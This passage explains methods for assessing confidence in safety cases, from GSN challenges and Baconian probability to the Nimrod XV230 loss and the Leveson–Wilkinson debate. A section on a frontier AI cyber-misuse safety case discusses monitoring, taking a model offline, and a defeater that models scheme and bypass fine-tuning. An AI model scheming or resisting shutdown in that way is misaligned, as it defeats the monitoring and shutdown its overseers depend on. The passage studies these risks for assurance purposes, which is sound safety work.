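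The hospital could address a deficit by testing the model on images from the second scanner, or by using it only with the first. Since a team could gather evidence forever, Hawkins and colleagues want the effort spent on each deficit to reflect the risk it carries. Experts judge how likely the assertion is to be false and how much harm that would do to the rest of the argument, and the paper deliberately avoids putting numbers on these judgements. In a large case, authors may also have to decide which arrows get no confidence argument at all. The paper reports clearer and smaller safety arguments from early experience, but gives no measurements.

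SCSC adopted assurance claim points in 2021 and refined them. A square on the box for the design document now concerns whether the document can be trusted, and a square on the arrow concerns whether it is the right document for that claim.

### Challenges drawn on the diagram

In a confidence argument, the author explains why readers should be satisfied. The 2021 standard also lets a critic draw an objection on the diagram. A dashed arrow with an open head, called Challenges, runs from a claim or an item of evidence to its target, which can be any box or arrow. If the challenge succeeds, a cross over the target marks it as defeated.

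In the hospital's diagram, the radiologist would add a circle for the record of which scanner produced each image and draw a dashed arrow from it to the assumption that the test images resemble those seen in use. Aiming the arrow at the test report would be a mistake, because the report may be accurate. SCSC warns that critics easily make this mistake with evidence that is valid in itself, and that it then becomes unclear how the defeat affects the rest of the argument.

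The hospital can dispute the radiologist's challenge, for example with measurements showing that the two scanners give nearly identical images. The cross then moves from the assumption to the challenge, and the assumption stands again. If the challenge and the hospital's response both remain on the diagram, a later reviewer can see that somebody questioned the assumption and how the hospital answered.

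When a challenge succeeds, people have to decide how it affects the rest of the argument. SCSC gives no rule for this and calls it a matter of expert judgement in each case. In one of its examples, a claim has three subclaims and a challenge defeats one of them. The experts decide that the other two still support the claim, though less strongly. Another group could decide otherwise, so SCSC suggests recording the reasons in the text that accompanies the diagram. A finished diagram may contain defeated boxes if the people responsible have accepted the doubt.

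### Eliminative argumentation

John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein of the Software Engineering Institute first set out eliminative argumentation in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (2012). In this method, evidence supports a claim only by removing reasons to doubt it, so a successful test does not support the claim until somebody explains which doubt it removes.

They call a reason for doubt a defeater, and distinguish three types. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false. An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence. An undercutting defeater is a reason the claim might not follow even from good evidence. The radiologist's doubt about the scanners is undercutting, because the claim about ranking could be false even if the test report is correct. SCSC uses "rebut" and "undercut" somewhat differently, and admits that its own standard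 is inconsistent about them.

Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, in *Eliminative Induction*, work through the claim that the keypad markings on a medical device are unambiguous. Experts reviewed the design and found no ambiguities, and logs of people using the keypad show no errors. The analysts then look for weaknesses in this evidence and find six:

- The experts may have reviewed an old design.
- Their review process may have been deficient.
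- The logs may be inaccurate.
- There may have been too few trials to bring out every ambiguity.
- The users may have been atypical.
- The conditions of use may have been atypical.

In the example, the analysts have dealt with the first four doubts but not the last two. They write their confidence in the claim as 4|6, read "four out of six", and call this a Baconian probability.

Baconian probability is named after Francis Bacon, who in 1620 proposed judging a general rule by how well it holds up in different circumstances, rather than by counting the cases that agree with it. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen later turned this into a system of grades. Graydon (2016), in *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation*, explains it with Cohen's example of Karl von Frisch, who studied whether bees can tell colours apart by testing whether they would return to sugar on a piece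 of blue cardboard. He varied the shape and smell of the food source in case the bees were relying on those. Repeating the same trial can expose a mistake, but only testing the rule in a new kind of circumstance can raise its grade.

Removing 7 of 9 defeaters does not mean that the claim has a 78% chance of being true. The claim could easily be false if one of the remaining two is the doubt about the hospital's scanners, or it could be almost certain if both are as remote as Graydon's example of a random memory error that corrupts a test report. An analyst could also split one of the seven removed defeaters into eleven smaller ones and reach 17 of 19 without learning anything. And the nine are only the doubts that somebody thought of. Goodenough and colleagues agree that an expression such as 7|9 is not a fraction. In an example of theirs that Graydon cites, the same gap in testing gives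 1|2 or 3|4, depending on how the analyst divides up the program. They advise looking at the doubts that remain, and in this example one doubt remains under either division.

Graydon thinks the counts mislead even as a ranking. Cohen put his tests in a fixed order, with the most revealing first, and each test included the variations from all the earlier ones. A hypothesis that passes the fourth test has also passed the first three, so it has better support than one that stops at the third, though nobody can say how much better. Goodenough and colleagues keep Cohen's notation but drop the order, so a claim with a higher count may have weaker support. They expect developers to leave out trivial defeaters, which would make the rest more nearly equal. Graydon answers that two honest analysts can still divide the same doubt differently. He knew of no study showing that the counts help, and recommended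 renaming them.

His criticism applies to the counts but not to the list of doubts. A reviewer can still look at the two open defeaters for the keypad and ask for trials with more typical users. The analysts decide which doubts to list and stop when a further doubt no longer seems credible, though Goodenough and colleagues accept that in principle the questioning never ends. BlackBerry QNX, a software company, used the technique in the 2018 certification of its operating system. It had combined GSN with probability networks for earlier certificates, and it considers the newer case more honest. That is a vendor's opinion of its own product, but the 2018 certification does show that the technique is usable in commercial certification.

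### Soundness before numbers

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby combine several of these ideas in Assurance 2.0. They hold that a justification should be *indefeasible*, meaning that its authors have considered and answered objections so thoroughly that no credible new information would change the decision to use the system. They don't believe any single measurement can capture this. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) describes an assessment with several parts, which people may interleave while still building the case.

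The main test is logical soundness, which an argument either has or lacks. The steps between claims have to be deductive, as Rushby has long argued, and the evidence at the bottom has to carry enough weight to pass a threshold. One way to measure weight is to compare how likely the evidence would be under rival claims. If the hospital's model gave 1 in 10,000 urgent images a low rank, it would have about a 74% chance of passing the 3,000-image test without an error, against 5% if the rate were 1 in 1,000. The perfect result favours the lower rate by roughly 15 to 1. But whatever the ratio, the argument is unsound as long as the hospital can't support the sideclaim that its test images resemble those in use.

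Some of the justification lies outside the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss an example from the researcher Michael Holloway, in which a teenager asks his father to let a friend, Tim, drive him to a game. The father wants a case that Tim is a safe driver. Holloway's argument is that Tim meets the legal requirements, has had no accidents, has a good reputation and has nothing going on in his life that would make him drive worse than usual. The father can reasonably wonder whether these four points are the right ones. Bloomfield and Rushby would have specialists develop and review a separate theory of safe driving by young men, which the argument then cites. This keeps the argument short, but the father has to judge whether the theory is credible and whether it applies to Tim.

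Authors also search for defeaters and record how they resolved each one. Bloomfield and Rushby want this search to be vigorous because of confirmation bias, the tendency to notice mainly what supports one's existing view. If a defeater holds up, the authors must repair the argument.

Bloomfield and Rushby calculate a probability for a case's top claim only when the case is sound, using the probabilities attached to the evidence. They see the result as useful mainly for deciding how much assurance work to do on less critical systems and for weighing the doubts that remain. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) still treats probability as one of four perspectives, alongside soundness, the search for defeaters and the remaining risks.

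Some doubts will always remain. Engineers may design a system to tolerate two faults, with good evidence that more are unlikely on any mission, and still have to consider a third. Bloomfield and Rushby would estimate how likely a third fault is and how bad the result would be, and then either accept the risk on the record or revise the design. The evaluators finish with a "sentencing statement", which explains how they understand the system, what they think of the case and whether they approve the system for use. Under this method, they decide for themselves which doubts are credible, how much evidence is enough and which risks are acceptable. Two evaluators could disagree about the third fault and reach opposite decisions on the same case, though each would have to give reasons in writing.

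## Can confidence be calculated up to the top claim?

An assessor can often put a probability on a claim at the bottom of an argument, because it rests on one particular test or analysis. Whoever decides whether to use the system would like a probability for the top claim. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives rules for calculating it from the probabilities of the bottom claims, one step at a time. The rules apply to arguments that have already passed the checks for soundness and defeaters, and the choice of rule depends on how the subclaims support the claim above them.

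In the X-ray example, the assessor's 95% confidence in the claim about ranking takes for granted the sideclaim that the test images resemble those in use, though they all came from one scanner. If the assessor is only 80% sure of the sideclaim (an invented number), confidence in the claim falls to 0.95 × 0.80, or 76%. Bloomfield and Rushby multiply by confidence in the sideclaim in this way at every step:

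confidence in the claim = combined confidence in the subclaims × confidence in the sideclaim

The multiplication counts the claim as false whenever the sideclaim is false. This is cautious, since the model might do just as well on images from the other scanner.

### Combining several subclaims

Suppose the hospital is 90% sure of its claim about ranking and 90% sure of its claim about outages, and the top claim needs both. If the two doubts are independent, so that finding one claim false would not change the chance that the other is true, the chance that both are true is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. This method is called the *product of confidences*. An assessor who does not know whether the doubts are independent can add them instead. Two doubts of 10% add up to 20%, so the chance that both claims are true is at least 80%. This method, the *sum of doubts*, gives a minimum that holds however the subclaims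 depend on each other.

Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend these two rules but no longer do so for general use. Under either rule, each additional subclaim that carries any doubt lowers confidence in the top claim, so large cases end up with very low figures. A team that identified thirty things to check would get a lower figure than a team that identified three.

Adding a different kind of evidence for the same claim should raise confidence in it. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, engineers want to show that a program has no unreachable code, meaning code that never runs in normal use but that a fault could trigger. Testing makes them 95% confident. Static analysis, in which a tool examines the code without running it, makes them 90% confident. If the two methods fail independently, the claim is in doubt only when both fail, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005. This calculation,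 the *product of doubts*, gives a confidence of 99.5%. But if the engineers are only 90% sure of the sideclaim that the methods are diverse and independent enough, the result drops to about 89.5%.

The resulting 89.5% is less than the 95% that testing provided alone. Bloomfield and Rushby take the drop to mean that diversity adds little when the sideclaim is weak, but static analysis surely didn't make the program worse. If the two methods miss the same faults, the engineers still have the evidence from testing. Bloomfield and Rushby's rule for completely overlapping support is to use the larger of the two confidences, here 95%. An assessor who assigned 99.5% confidence if the sideclaim is true and 95% if it is false would get about 99% overall. The 89.5% figure is therefore safe to quote, but it is a poor guide to whether the static analysis was worth paying for.

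This calculation also doesn't match the soundness check that comes before it. The argument is sound only if both subclaims are true, but under the product of doubts, either one being true is enough to count towards confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge the difference and defend it. In their view, logic is used to determine whether the claim follows, while confidence depends on how many possible concerns have been removed.

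Their last main rule is for subclaims that cover separate parts of the risk. Suppose 60% of the risk comes from one hazard alone, 30% from another alone, and 10% from everything else, including both hazards at once. The engineers are 90%, 95% and 80% confident that they have dealt with these. The *weighted sum* is

0.6 × 90% + 0.3 × 95% + 0.1 × 80% = 90.5%

and 99% confidence in the sideclaim, that the three parts are separate and complete, brings it down to 89.6%.

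The weighted sum is correct for a single emergency that falls into exactly one of the three parts, with a 60% chance that it involves the first hazard alone, and so on. A system in service for years may meet all three parts, and the chance that the engineers have dealt with all of them can't be higher than 80%, their confidence in the weakest one. If the top claim is that the engineers have dealt with every hazard, they need one of the two older rules. The weighted sum is closer to an estimate of how much of the risk they have dealt with.

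The choice of rule can matter far more than the evidence. The table shows the result each rule gives for twenty subclaims when the assessor is 95% confident in each, before any multiplication for the sideclaim. Each *c* is the confidence in a subclaim, and each *d* is the doubt, 1 − *c*.

| Rule | Formula | When it fits | Twenty subclaims at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of confidences | *c*₁ × *c*₂ × … × *c*ₙ | The claim needs every subclaim, and the doubts are independent | 36% |
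| Sum of doubts | 1 − (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₙ), or 0 if this is negative | The claim needs every subclaim, and nobody knows how the doubts are related | 0% |
| Product of doubts | 1 − *d*₁ × *d*₂ × … × *d*ₙ | Each subclaim supports the whole claim in its own independent way | Almost 100% |
| Weighted sum | *w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*c*ₙ, with weights that add up to 1 | The subclaims cover separate parts of the risk | 95% |

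Even if everyone agrees that the claim needs all twenty subclaims, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that they are all true could be anywhere from 0% to 95%. It is 95% if all the doubts come from one possible problem, such as a faulty dataset behind all twenty tests, because the subclaims are then true or false together. It is 0% if the doubts never coincide, because exactly one of the twenty is then always false. Real cases lie somewhere between, and a GSN diagram doesn't show how much the doubts overlap.

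### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

A probability of 50% can mean that the assessor has no evidence, or that there is plenty of evidence and it points both ways. Subjective logic, a calculus that the computer scientist Audun Jøsang developed, keeps these apart. It divides an opinion about a statement into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. After *r* observations in favour of the statement and *s* against it, the opinion is

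belief = *r* / (*r* + *s* + 2)

disbelief = *s* / (*r* + *s* + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2)

The 2 is a conventional choice, and a larger number would make uncertainty shrink more slowly. With no observations, the opinion is (0, 0, 1), which is pure uncertainty. With 49 observations in favour and 49 against, it is (0.49, 0.49, 0.02). An opinion also includes a base rate, the probability that the assessor would give the statement without any evidence. The opinion can be converted to a single probability by adding the belief to the base rate times the uncertainty. With the usual base rate of 0.5, both opinions come to 50%.

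*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* applies this to a whole GSN diagram. The assessor gives one opinion on each item of evidence and two on each link, one assuming the premise is true and one assuming it is false. Conjunction combines subclaims when a claim needs all of them, and disjunction combines them when it needs only one. When several independent sources bear on the same claim, cumulative fusion pools them, and uncertainty falls as sources are added.

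In the paper's worked example, the top claim needs two subclaims. One is that the engineers have mitigated a certain hazard. This subclaim has two lines of support, but only the first has evidence so far. The other subclaim is true if either of two alternative safety measures works. The opinion on the evidence for the hazard's mitigation is (0.9, 0, 0.1), and the opinions on the evidence for the two measures are (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). Every link has belief of 0.95 and uncertainty of 0.05 if its premise is true, and complete disbelief if its premise is false.

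Fusion leaves the hazard subclaim at (0.82, 0, 0.18). The empty line of support has no effect, which seems right. Disjunction puts the subclaim about the safety measures at (0.85, 0.05, 0.10), with higher belief than either measure would have alone. Conjunction and a final link bring the top claim to (0.74, 0.05, 0.21), if the diagram's one assumption is true.

A reader learns more from this than from a single probability. The disbelief of 0.05 comes entirely from the evidence against the two safety measures, so the engineers would have to look at those measures again. The uncertainty of 0.21 comes from missing evidence, some of which they could still collect. But collecting it can't remove all the uncertainty. Even with complete belief in all three items of evidence, belief in the top claim reaches only 0.86, mainly because the links themselves are uncertain.

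The paper acknowledges two weaknesses. Conjunction, disjunction and cumulative fusion assume that the opinions come from separate bodies of evidence, but several measurements of a machine-learning model often come from the same dataset. Someone also has to supply an opinion about each link, and the number of links increases as the argument grows. The paper gives every link in its example the same values.

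Bloomfield and Rushby object more fundamentally to calculations of this type. They think disbelief should not be passed up to the top claim in a finished case, because the people building the case should already have answered the objection behind it or repaired the argument. That is reasonable for a finished case, but an argument still under review will contain evidence against it, and a three-part opinion at least lets the reviewer record that evidence.

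### Bayesian networks

Simple formulas don't work when subclaims depend on each other in complicated ways. A Bayesian network is a diagram of these dependencies. Each node is an uncertain statement, and arrows lead to it from the statements that affect it. A table for each node gives its probability for every combination of those statements being true or false. Software can then calculate how new evidence about one statement changes the probabilities of the rest.

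Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate this with software testing. Engineers use the same specification to derive both a program and a test oracle, which decides whether each test result is right. In their example, which uses numbers "plucked from the air", the specification is 99% likely to be correct. If it is, the program is 99% likely to be correct and the oracle 95%. If it isn't, these probabilities fall to 50% and 2%.

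The program has a 1.5% chance of being faulty and the oracle a 5.9% chance. If these faults were independent, both would be faulty about 0.09% of the time. But one bad specification can make both faulty, which raises the calculated probability to 0.54%, six times as much. This combination is dangerous because a faulty program is more likely to pass its tests when the oracle is also faulty. In Bloomfield and Rushby's table, it passes 5% of the time with a good oracle and 30% of the time with a faulty one.

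A GSN diagram would not contain the arrow from the specification to the oracle, so nobody can produce such a network automatically from an argument. Someone who understands the system has to build it. Bloomfield and Rushby would build one only for steps with complex dependencies, and use the simpler rules elsewhere.

### Counterexamples to nine methods

Researchers began proposing ways to calculate confidence in a safety argument in the 1990s. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve of them for NASA. Five used Bayesian networks and one used weighted averages. The other six used Dempster–Shafer theory or close relatives such as subjective logic. Dempster–Shafer theory distinguishes a lack of evidence for a claim from evidence against it.

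Most of the proposals came with one example in which the method gave a plausible answer. This is weak evidence, because a bad method can also give a plausible answer once. Graydon and Holloway reproduced the example where they could, then changed some of the inputs. They kept as much of the original structure and weights as possible to avoid the objection that they had misused the method. For nine of the twelve proposals, they found a variation with an implausible result. They could not test the other three this way, because two had no worked example to reproduce and the third's example was unsuitable for building variations.

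In several of the counterexamples, good evidence hides bad evidence. The weighted-average method scores each claim from −2 (strongly unsatisfied) to 2 (strongly satisfied). Graydon and Holloway imagined a system with ten hazards. The evidence for nine is excellent, but the only evidence about the tenth is the responsible engineer's opinion that it probably isn't under control. The claim that the system is safe still scores 1.85. When they combined the nine well-controlled hazards into one broad hazard, the score fell to 1.25, even though the system and the evidence were the same. A method based on Dempster–Shafer theory also gave very high confidence in safety when confidence was very high in three of four safety requirements but very low in the fourth.

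Another counterexample concerns a Bayesian network from a paper by Xingyu Zhao and colleagues. The argument is that a system is safe because the engineers have eliminated hazards A and B, which obviously depends on there being no other hazards. When confidence that the hazard list is complete is 99.9%, the network gives 90.0% confidence in safety. Graydon and Holloway lowered confidence in the list to 0.1%, and confidence in safety fell only to 86.4%. (Bloomfield and Rushby print the lower input as 0.01%, but the table in the NASA report has 0.1%.)

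The cause is a single table in the network, which assigns at least an 80% chance that the premises are adequate even when the hazard list is incomplete. Doubt about the list can therefore lower confidence in safety by at most a fifth. Zhao and colleagues had called the numbers in this table very arbitrary and recommended that experts discuss them. A better table would have fixed the example, but a user who saw only the final 86.4% would have had no reason to suspect the table.

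Graydon and Holloway also looked for evidence that any of the methods work, and found very little. In one experiment, 31 master's students judged the strength of argument steps on a five-point scale. The method's predictions differed from their judgments by a root mean square of 0.66 to 1.10 points, about as much as the students' own judgments differed when they rated the same step twice. This is mildly encouraging, but the experimenters had used the students' answers to set the method's parameters, and the students may have been wrong. The only other evidence was a survey in which 13 of 21 safety experts agreed, after a presentation, that a method would make assessments more accurate, while the other eight were neutral.

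### Does it help to check soundness first?

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the counterexamples calculate confidence for arguments that should already have been rejected. Someone with only 0.1% confidence in a hazard list could not judge it complete, so the argument is unsound and its confidence is not calculated. The same reasoning applies to the tenth hazard.

Checking for soundness deals with the hazard list, but multiplying by confidence in the sideclaim would have dealt with it anyway. In Zhao's example, there is 90% confidence that the engineers have eliminated the two known hazards. Multiplying this by 99.9% confidence in the list gives 89.9%. Using the original paper's 85% instead gives 76.5%, and using 0.1% gives 0.09%. These answers are sensible even if the assessor forgets to check for soundness.

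Hidden weaknesses are harder to rule out, because assessors can accept a subclaim that is still fairly weak. Suppose they accept twenty subclaims as true, with 99% confidence in nineteen and 80% in the last. With equal weights, the weighted sum is 98%, so the weak subclaim barely lowers it. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that calculating confidence exposes such subclaims. It does if somebody reads all twenty numbers, but not if the decision-maker sees only the top one. Multiplying the confidences would give 66%, and Bloomfield and Rushby do suggest keeping the older rules as an extra warning of weak subclaims.

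The check for soundness also needs a cut-off, and they don't supply one here. They reject the argument at 0.1% but go ahead with the calculation at 85%, so they apparently consider an argument sound even with a 15% chance that the hazard list is incomplete. Another assessor might well disagree.

Weighting each subclaim by the share of risk it covers answers Graydon and Holloway's complaint about redrawing hazards better than the reply Bloomfield and Rushby emphasise. Two subclaims with 95% and 50% confidence have a plain average of 72.5%. If the stronger one is split into ten subclaims, each still at 95%, the average rises to 90.9% because every subclaim counts equally. Bloomfield and Rushby call this contrived. They say that arguments divide naturally, and that a tenth of a test campaign would deserve less confidence than the whole. That works for test campaigns but not obviously for hazards,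 since ten small hazards may each be as well understood as the big one they came from. With weighting by risk, if the original subclaim covered half the risk, its ten parts together still cover half, and the result stays at 72.5%.

Graydon and Holloway also wanted controlled experiments or historical studies, not just an absence of known counterexamples, before anyone relied on these numbers to release a safety-critical system. Bloomfield and Rushby present neither, but their claims are more modest than those in some earlier proposals, since they base the main decision on the checks for soundness and defeaters.

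A decision-maker can't work out the risk from a confidence figure alone, even a trustworthy one, because the risk also depends on how bad things are if the argument is wrong. The earlier bound of about 1 urgent image in 20 assumed that the hospital's model would certainly fail if the argument were wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby would replace that assumption with an estimate, which may be the hardest number to find because the hospital has to imagine how its own argument fails.

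### A cyber-misuse argument for an AI model

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* applies the two older rules to part of a safety case for an advanced AI model. The case's top claim is that deploying the model does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. Nobody can test in advance for new types of attack, so for these the argument relies on the developer reacting quickly. One claim is that the developer will need at most seven days to detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline. Three subclaims account for the seven days: monitoring detects every such attack within one day, the developer updates the safety case within five more days, and the model goes offline within one day of the top claim becoming false.

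The researchers made up probabilities for illustration. They put the evidence for the three subclaims at 60%, 90% and 80%, the sideclaims attached to them at 80%, 90% and 70%, and the sideclaim for combining them at 80%. The product of these seven numbers is about 17%. The seven doubts add up to 150%, so the sum of doubts gives a confidence of zero.

More optimistic inputs would raise the result, but reaching 95% for this one fragment would require about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven parts, and the complete safety case is much larger. One of the seven is partly a forecast of whether executives would switch off a product even if this badly hurt the company. It is hard to see what evidence could make anyone 99.3% sure of that.

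Bloomfield and Rushby later went back to this example to see whether their new rules would be kinder to it. They concluded that the product is exactly right here, because each subclaim starts from the success of the one before:

confidence = *P*(detection) × *P*(revision, given detection) × *P*(removal, given both)

(The researchers report 21.8%, leaving out the 80% for the final sideclaim.) Strictly, though, the calculation gives the probability that the developer meets all three deadlines, while the claim is only about the total time. If detection takes two days and the update takes four, the developer has missed a deadline but can still have the model offline within the week. The researchers noticed that time saved at one stage is available at another, and that the three stages may share a budget and staff, so they could all go wrong together.

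The researchers also tried to get less arbitrary probabilities from language models. In the Delphi method, experts make estimates, see a summary of each other's answers, and revise their own over several rounds. The researchers had no panel of experts, so they used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and assigned them 40 roles such as macroeconomist and policy analyst. There were up to five rounds, ending early if the estimates came close enough together.

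In a trial, the panel forecast the answers to 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, meaning its probabilities more closely matched how often the events happened. It also tended to avoid probabilities near 0% or 100%.

The panel then estimated how likely each of eight defeaters in the cyber-misuse case was to hold up. Seven of the estimates were between 62% and 73%, including 69% for the concern that serious attacks may stay undisclosed and 67% for the concern that developers have reasons not to shut a model down. The eighth estimate, for the possibility that models scheme and bypass fine-tuning, was 19%. When the researchers repeated the whole procedure ten times, the estimates typically varied by four to seven percentage points.

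They regard this consistency as a strength, and it does mean an outsider could rerun the procedure and get similar numbers. But fifty copies of one model share the same training and blind spots, so they can agree and all be wrong. Seven estimates within eleven points of each other also don't help much in deciding which doubt is the most serious. The Metaculus trial doesn't settle the matter, because anyone could look up the answers to its questions afterwards, while a doubt about a safety case may never be resolved.

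The numbers were more useful for deciding what to work on next. Removing a doubt about detection would raise confidence in the seven-day claim from 17% to 25%, while removing a doubt about the shutdown would raise it only to 20%. The researchers combined these gains with how likely each doubt was to hold up and how much work it would take to investigate, again using made-up values, and ranked the detection doubt first. In their formula the likelihoods are about ten times as large as the gains, so the gains hardly affect the ranking unless given extra weight. The researchers came to agree with Bloomfield and Rushby that the calculations are best for comparisons and "what if" questions, and that nobody should trust the absolute figure for the top claim.

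### What practitioners use

People who build and review assurance cases seem to have reached a similar view without the mathematics. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a 2025 interview study in which 19 practitioners described how they gain confidence in a case. Most often, they had colleagues review it, searched for defeaters, or compared it with a checklist. They preferred qualitative methods and doubted that a nuanced assessment could be "reduced to a number". Nineteen people are too few to show how common these views are across industries, but Bloomfield and Rushby say participants in other surveys and experiments were not enthusiastic either.

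Some of the practitioners' complaints apply to any formal method of assessing confidence, with or without numbers. These are the extra work, the lack of good guidance, and results that depend on who does the assessment and who interprets it. The complaint about work is easy to believe, because an assessor using subjective logic on a case with 300 steps would need 600 opinions about the links before considering any of the evidence.

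## Do assurance cases make systems safer?

Assurance cases are worthwhile only if they help to prevent harm. The best-documented failure is the safety case for the Nimrod, a maritime reconnaissance aircraft that entered service with the Royal Air Force in 1969. On 2 September 2006, the Nimrod XV230 refuelled in mid-air over Afghanistan. Haddon-Cave (2013) recounts in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* that the crew had fire and smoke warnings within 90 seconds of finishing refuelling. Six minutes after the first warning, the aircraft exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The fire was in a part of the fuselage that nobody could reach in flight and that had no automatic fire suppression.

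Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, investigated the loss for the government and concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had probably overflowed during refuelling and run back into a bay that contained a very hot air duct. The danger had built up as engineers fitted the duct in about 1969, added a supplementary air-conditioning system in about 1979, and installed permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989.

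### The Nimrod safety case

British regulations began to require safety cases for military aircraft in September 2002. BAE Systems, the successor to the Nimrod's makers, carried out the first two phases of the aircraft's safety case, and the Ministry of Defence (MOD) team responsible for the aircraft carried out the third, finishing in 2005. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. According to Haddon-Cave, the people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they wrote the case to document what they thought they already knew.

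The flying record was weaker evidence than it looked. For much of that time the aircraft lacked the permanent refuelling equipment that was the most likely source of the fuel. From the late 1990s the air force also used its Nimrods more heavily and repeatedly postponed their retirement. In November 2004, with the safety case still unfinished, an air-conditioning duct ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought the rupture should have been a "wake up call".

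The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, the British regulator's guide for military aircraft, lists the errors. The bay had no fire detection or suppression system, though the case stated that one protected it. Crews used the hot duct throughout the flight for air conditioning, not only while the engines were starting, as the case stated. According to the case, insulation kept the surface of the ducts cooler, but the insulation had gaps and some parts of the ducts had none.

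Anyone who flew or maintained Nimrods could have corrected at least some of this. But Haddon-Cave found that nobody at RAF Kinloss, the fleet's base, had helped write the case, and very few people there knew it existed. The full version was accessible from a single terminal at a BAE site.

The case also gave the likelihood of a leak from a fuel coupling as once in a million flying hours. By 2006, the fleet of operational Nimrods was having about one such leak a fortnight. If the estimate was for a whole aircraft, nearly 3,000 Nimrods would have had to fly continuously to produce that many leaks.

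BAE left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". H73, the fire hazard from the duct, was both. Haddon-Cave found that at handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately did not disclose how much remained. The MOD team then assessed the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "tolerable". In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*, BAE apologised and accepted full responsibility for failings in applying its own procedures.

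QinetiQ should have caught this. It sent an inadequately briefed representative to the critical handover meeting, then signed off BAE's work without reading any of BAE's reports. The MOD team had not read the reports carefully and had not properly appointed an independent safety adviser to audit the case.

Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have exposed the fire risk and prevented the loss. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* instead treats the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident and an example of a "Paperwork Culture". Both readings have some merit. The design flaws were much older than the safety case, so the aircraft would have been dangerous without one. But the case made the danger harder to see, because an engineer who reads that a bay has fire suppression has less reason to worry about a fire there.

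### What Haddon-Cave recommended

Haddon-Cave wanted the MOD to keep safety cases but stop outsourcing them. He said they should be short, easy to understand and in proportion to the risk, and that the people who fly and maintain the aircraft should have a major role in writing them. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", because the old name implies that the aircraft is already safe. A risk case would be "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP".

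The MOD accepted 80 of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations, according to his statement on the *Nimrod Review* (2009), but the new name did not last. The Military Aviation Authority's manual still uses "safety case" and defines it as a case that a system is safe. The manual also reports that well-meaning organisations too often collected evidence without an argument connecting it. Kelly had made much the same complaint years before.

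Haddon-Cave's complaints about GSN concern how people use it. He objected to consultants who charged large sums for oversized diagrams, and later warned that a diagram with safety as its ultimate goal can become a self-fulfilling prophecy. He also recommended Kelly's 2008 article *Are Safety Cases Working?*, which is more favourable to the notation. According to the Military Aviation Authority's summary, Kelly thinks that GSN can be very helpful in developing and presenting an argument, but that complex, colourful diagrams easily dazzle people and make them overconfident.

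Few of these problems were new or limited to military aircraft. A former railway inspector had told Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" instead of checking what was happening on the ground. They seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

### Does arguing for safety invite bias?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks that having to argue that a system is safe leads people, through confirmation bias, to write incorrect safety cases. She examined safety cases as a way of regulating in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) and later summarised her objections on the System Safety mailing list. She says most of the published safety cases she has seen were incorrect. In her view, adding a reviewer does not remove the bias, because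 reviewers have it too, and regulators would need an impractical amount of expertise to judge every argument individually. She expects prescriptive rules based on past experience to work better. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) describes a safety case free of this bias as extremely difficult or even impossible to produce.

The Nimrod fits Leveson's description, though people believed the aircraft was safe before the safety case was written. The same people might have filled in a checklist just as carelessly. Her argument therefore depends on whether engineers are more biased when asked to argue that a system is safe than when asked to show that they followed the rules.

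Peter Wilkinson, who helped develop the offshore safety case regime at HSE, points out in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that prescriptive rules also rest on an unproven claim, namely that whoever follows them will be safe. To counter confirmation bias, he proposes a regulator with the skill and status to challenge each case rigorously, but Leveson's point about reviewers applies to that regulator too. In a later exchange on the mailing list, another participant suggested that the two sides were closer than they seemed. He held that all safety assurance needs strong review, and took Leveson to mean that strong prescription reduces the effort of reviewing.

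Whether assurance cases make systems safer probably depends on the industry. Leveson compares safety cases with the regime for American nuclear submarines. Wilkinson replies that one organisation runs those submarines and has only a few classes of them, so detailed rules are practical. Offshore installations differ in design, equipment and ownership, and he doubts that rule-makers could have kept up with their technology.

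Leveson wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had "much higher accident rates". Wilkinson objects that she gives no source and that published North Sea data do not support her claim. But the HSE figures he cites start in the late 1990s, several years after the offshore regime began, so they can't show whether accidents fell at that time.

### Looking for ways the system could be unsafe

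Leveson also objects to the timing of assurance work. Her *White Paper on Limitations of Safety Assurance and Goal Structuring Notation (GSN)* (2020) begins with the effort people put into assuring safety after a design is complete, when a serious problem may be too expensive to fix. Kelly calls the likely result an "apologetic safety case", in which the writer explains that something doesn't quite work as intended but is acceptable anyway.

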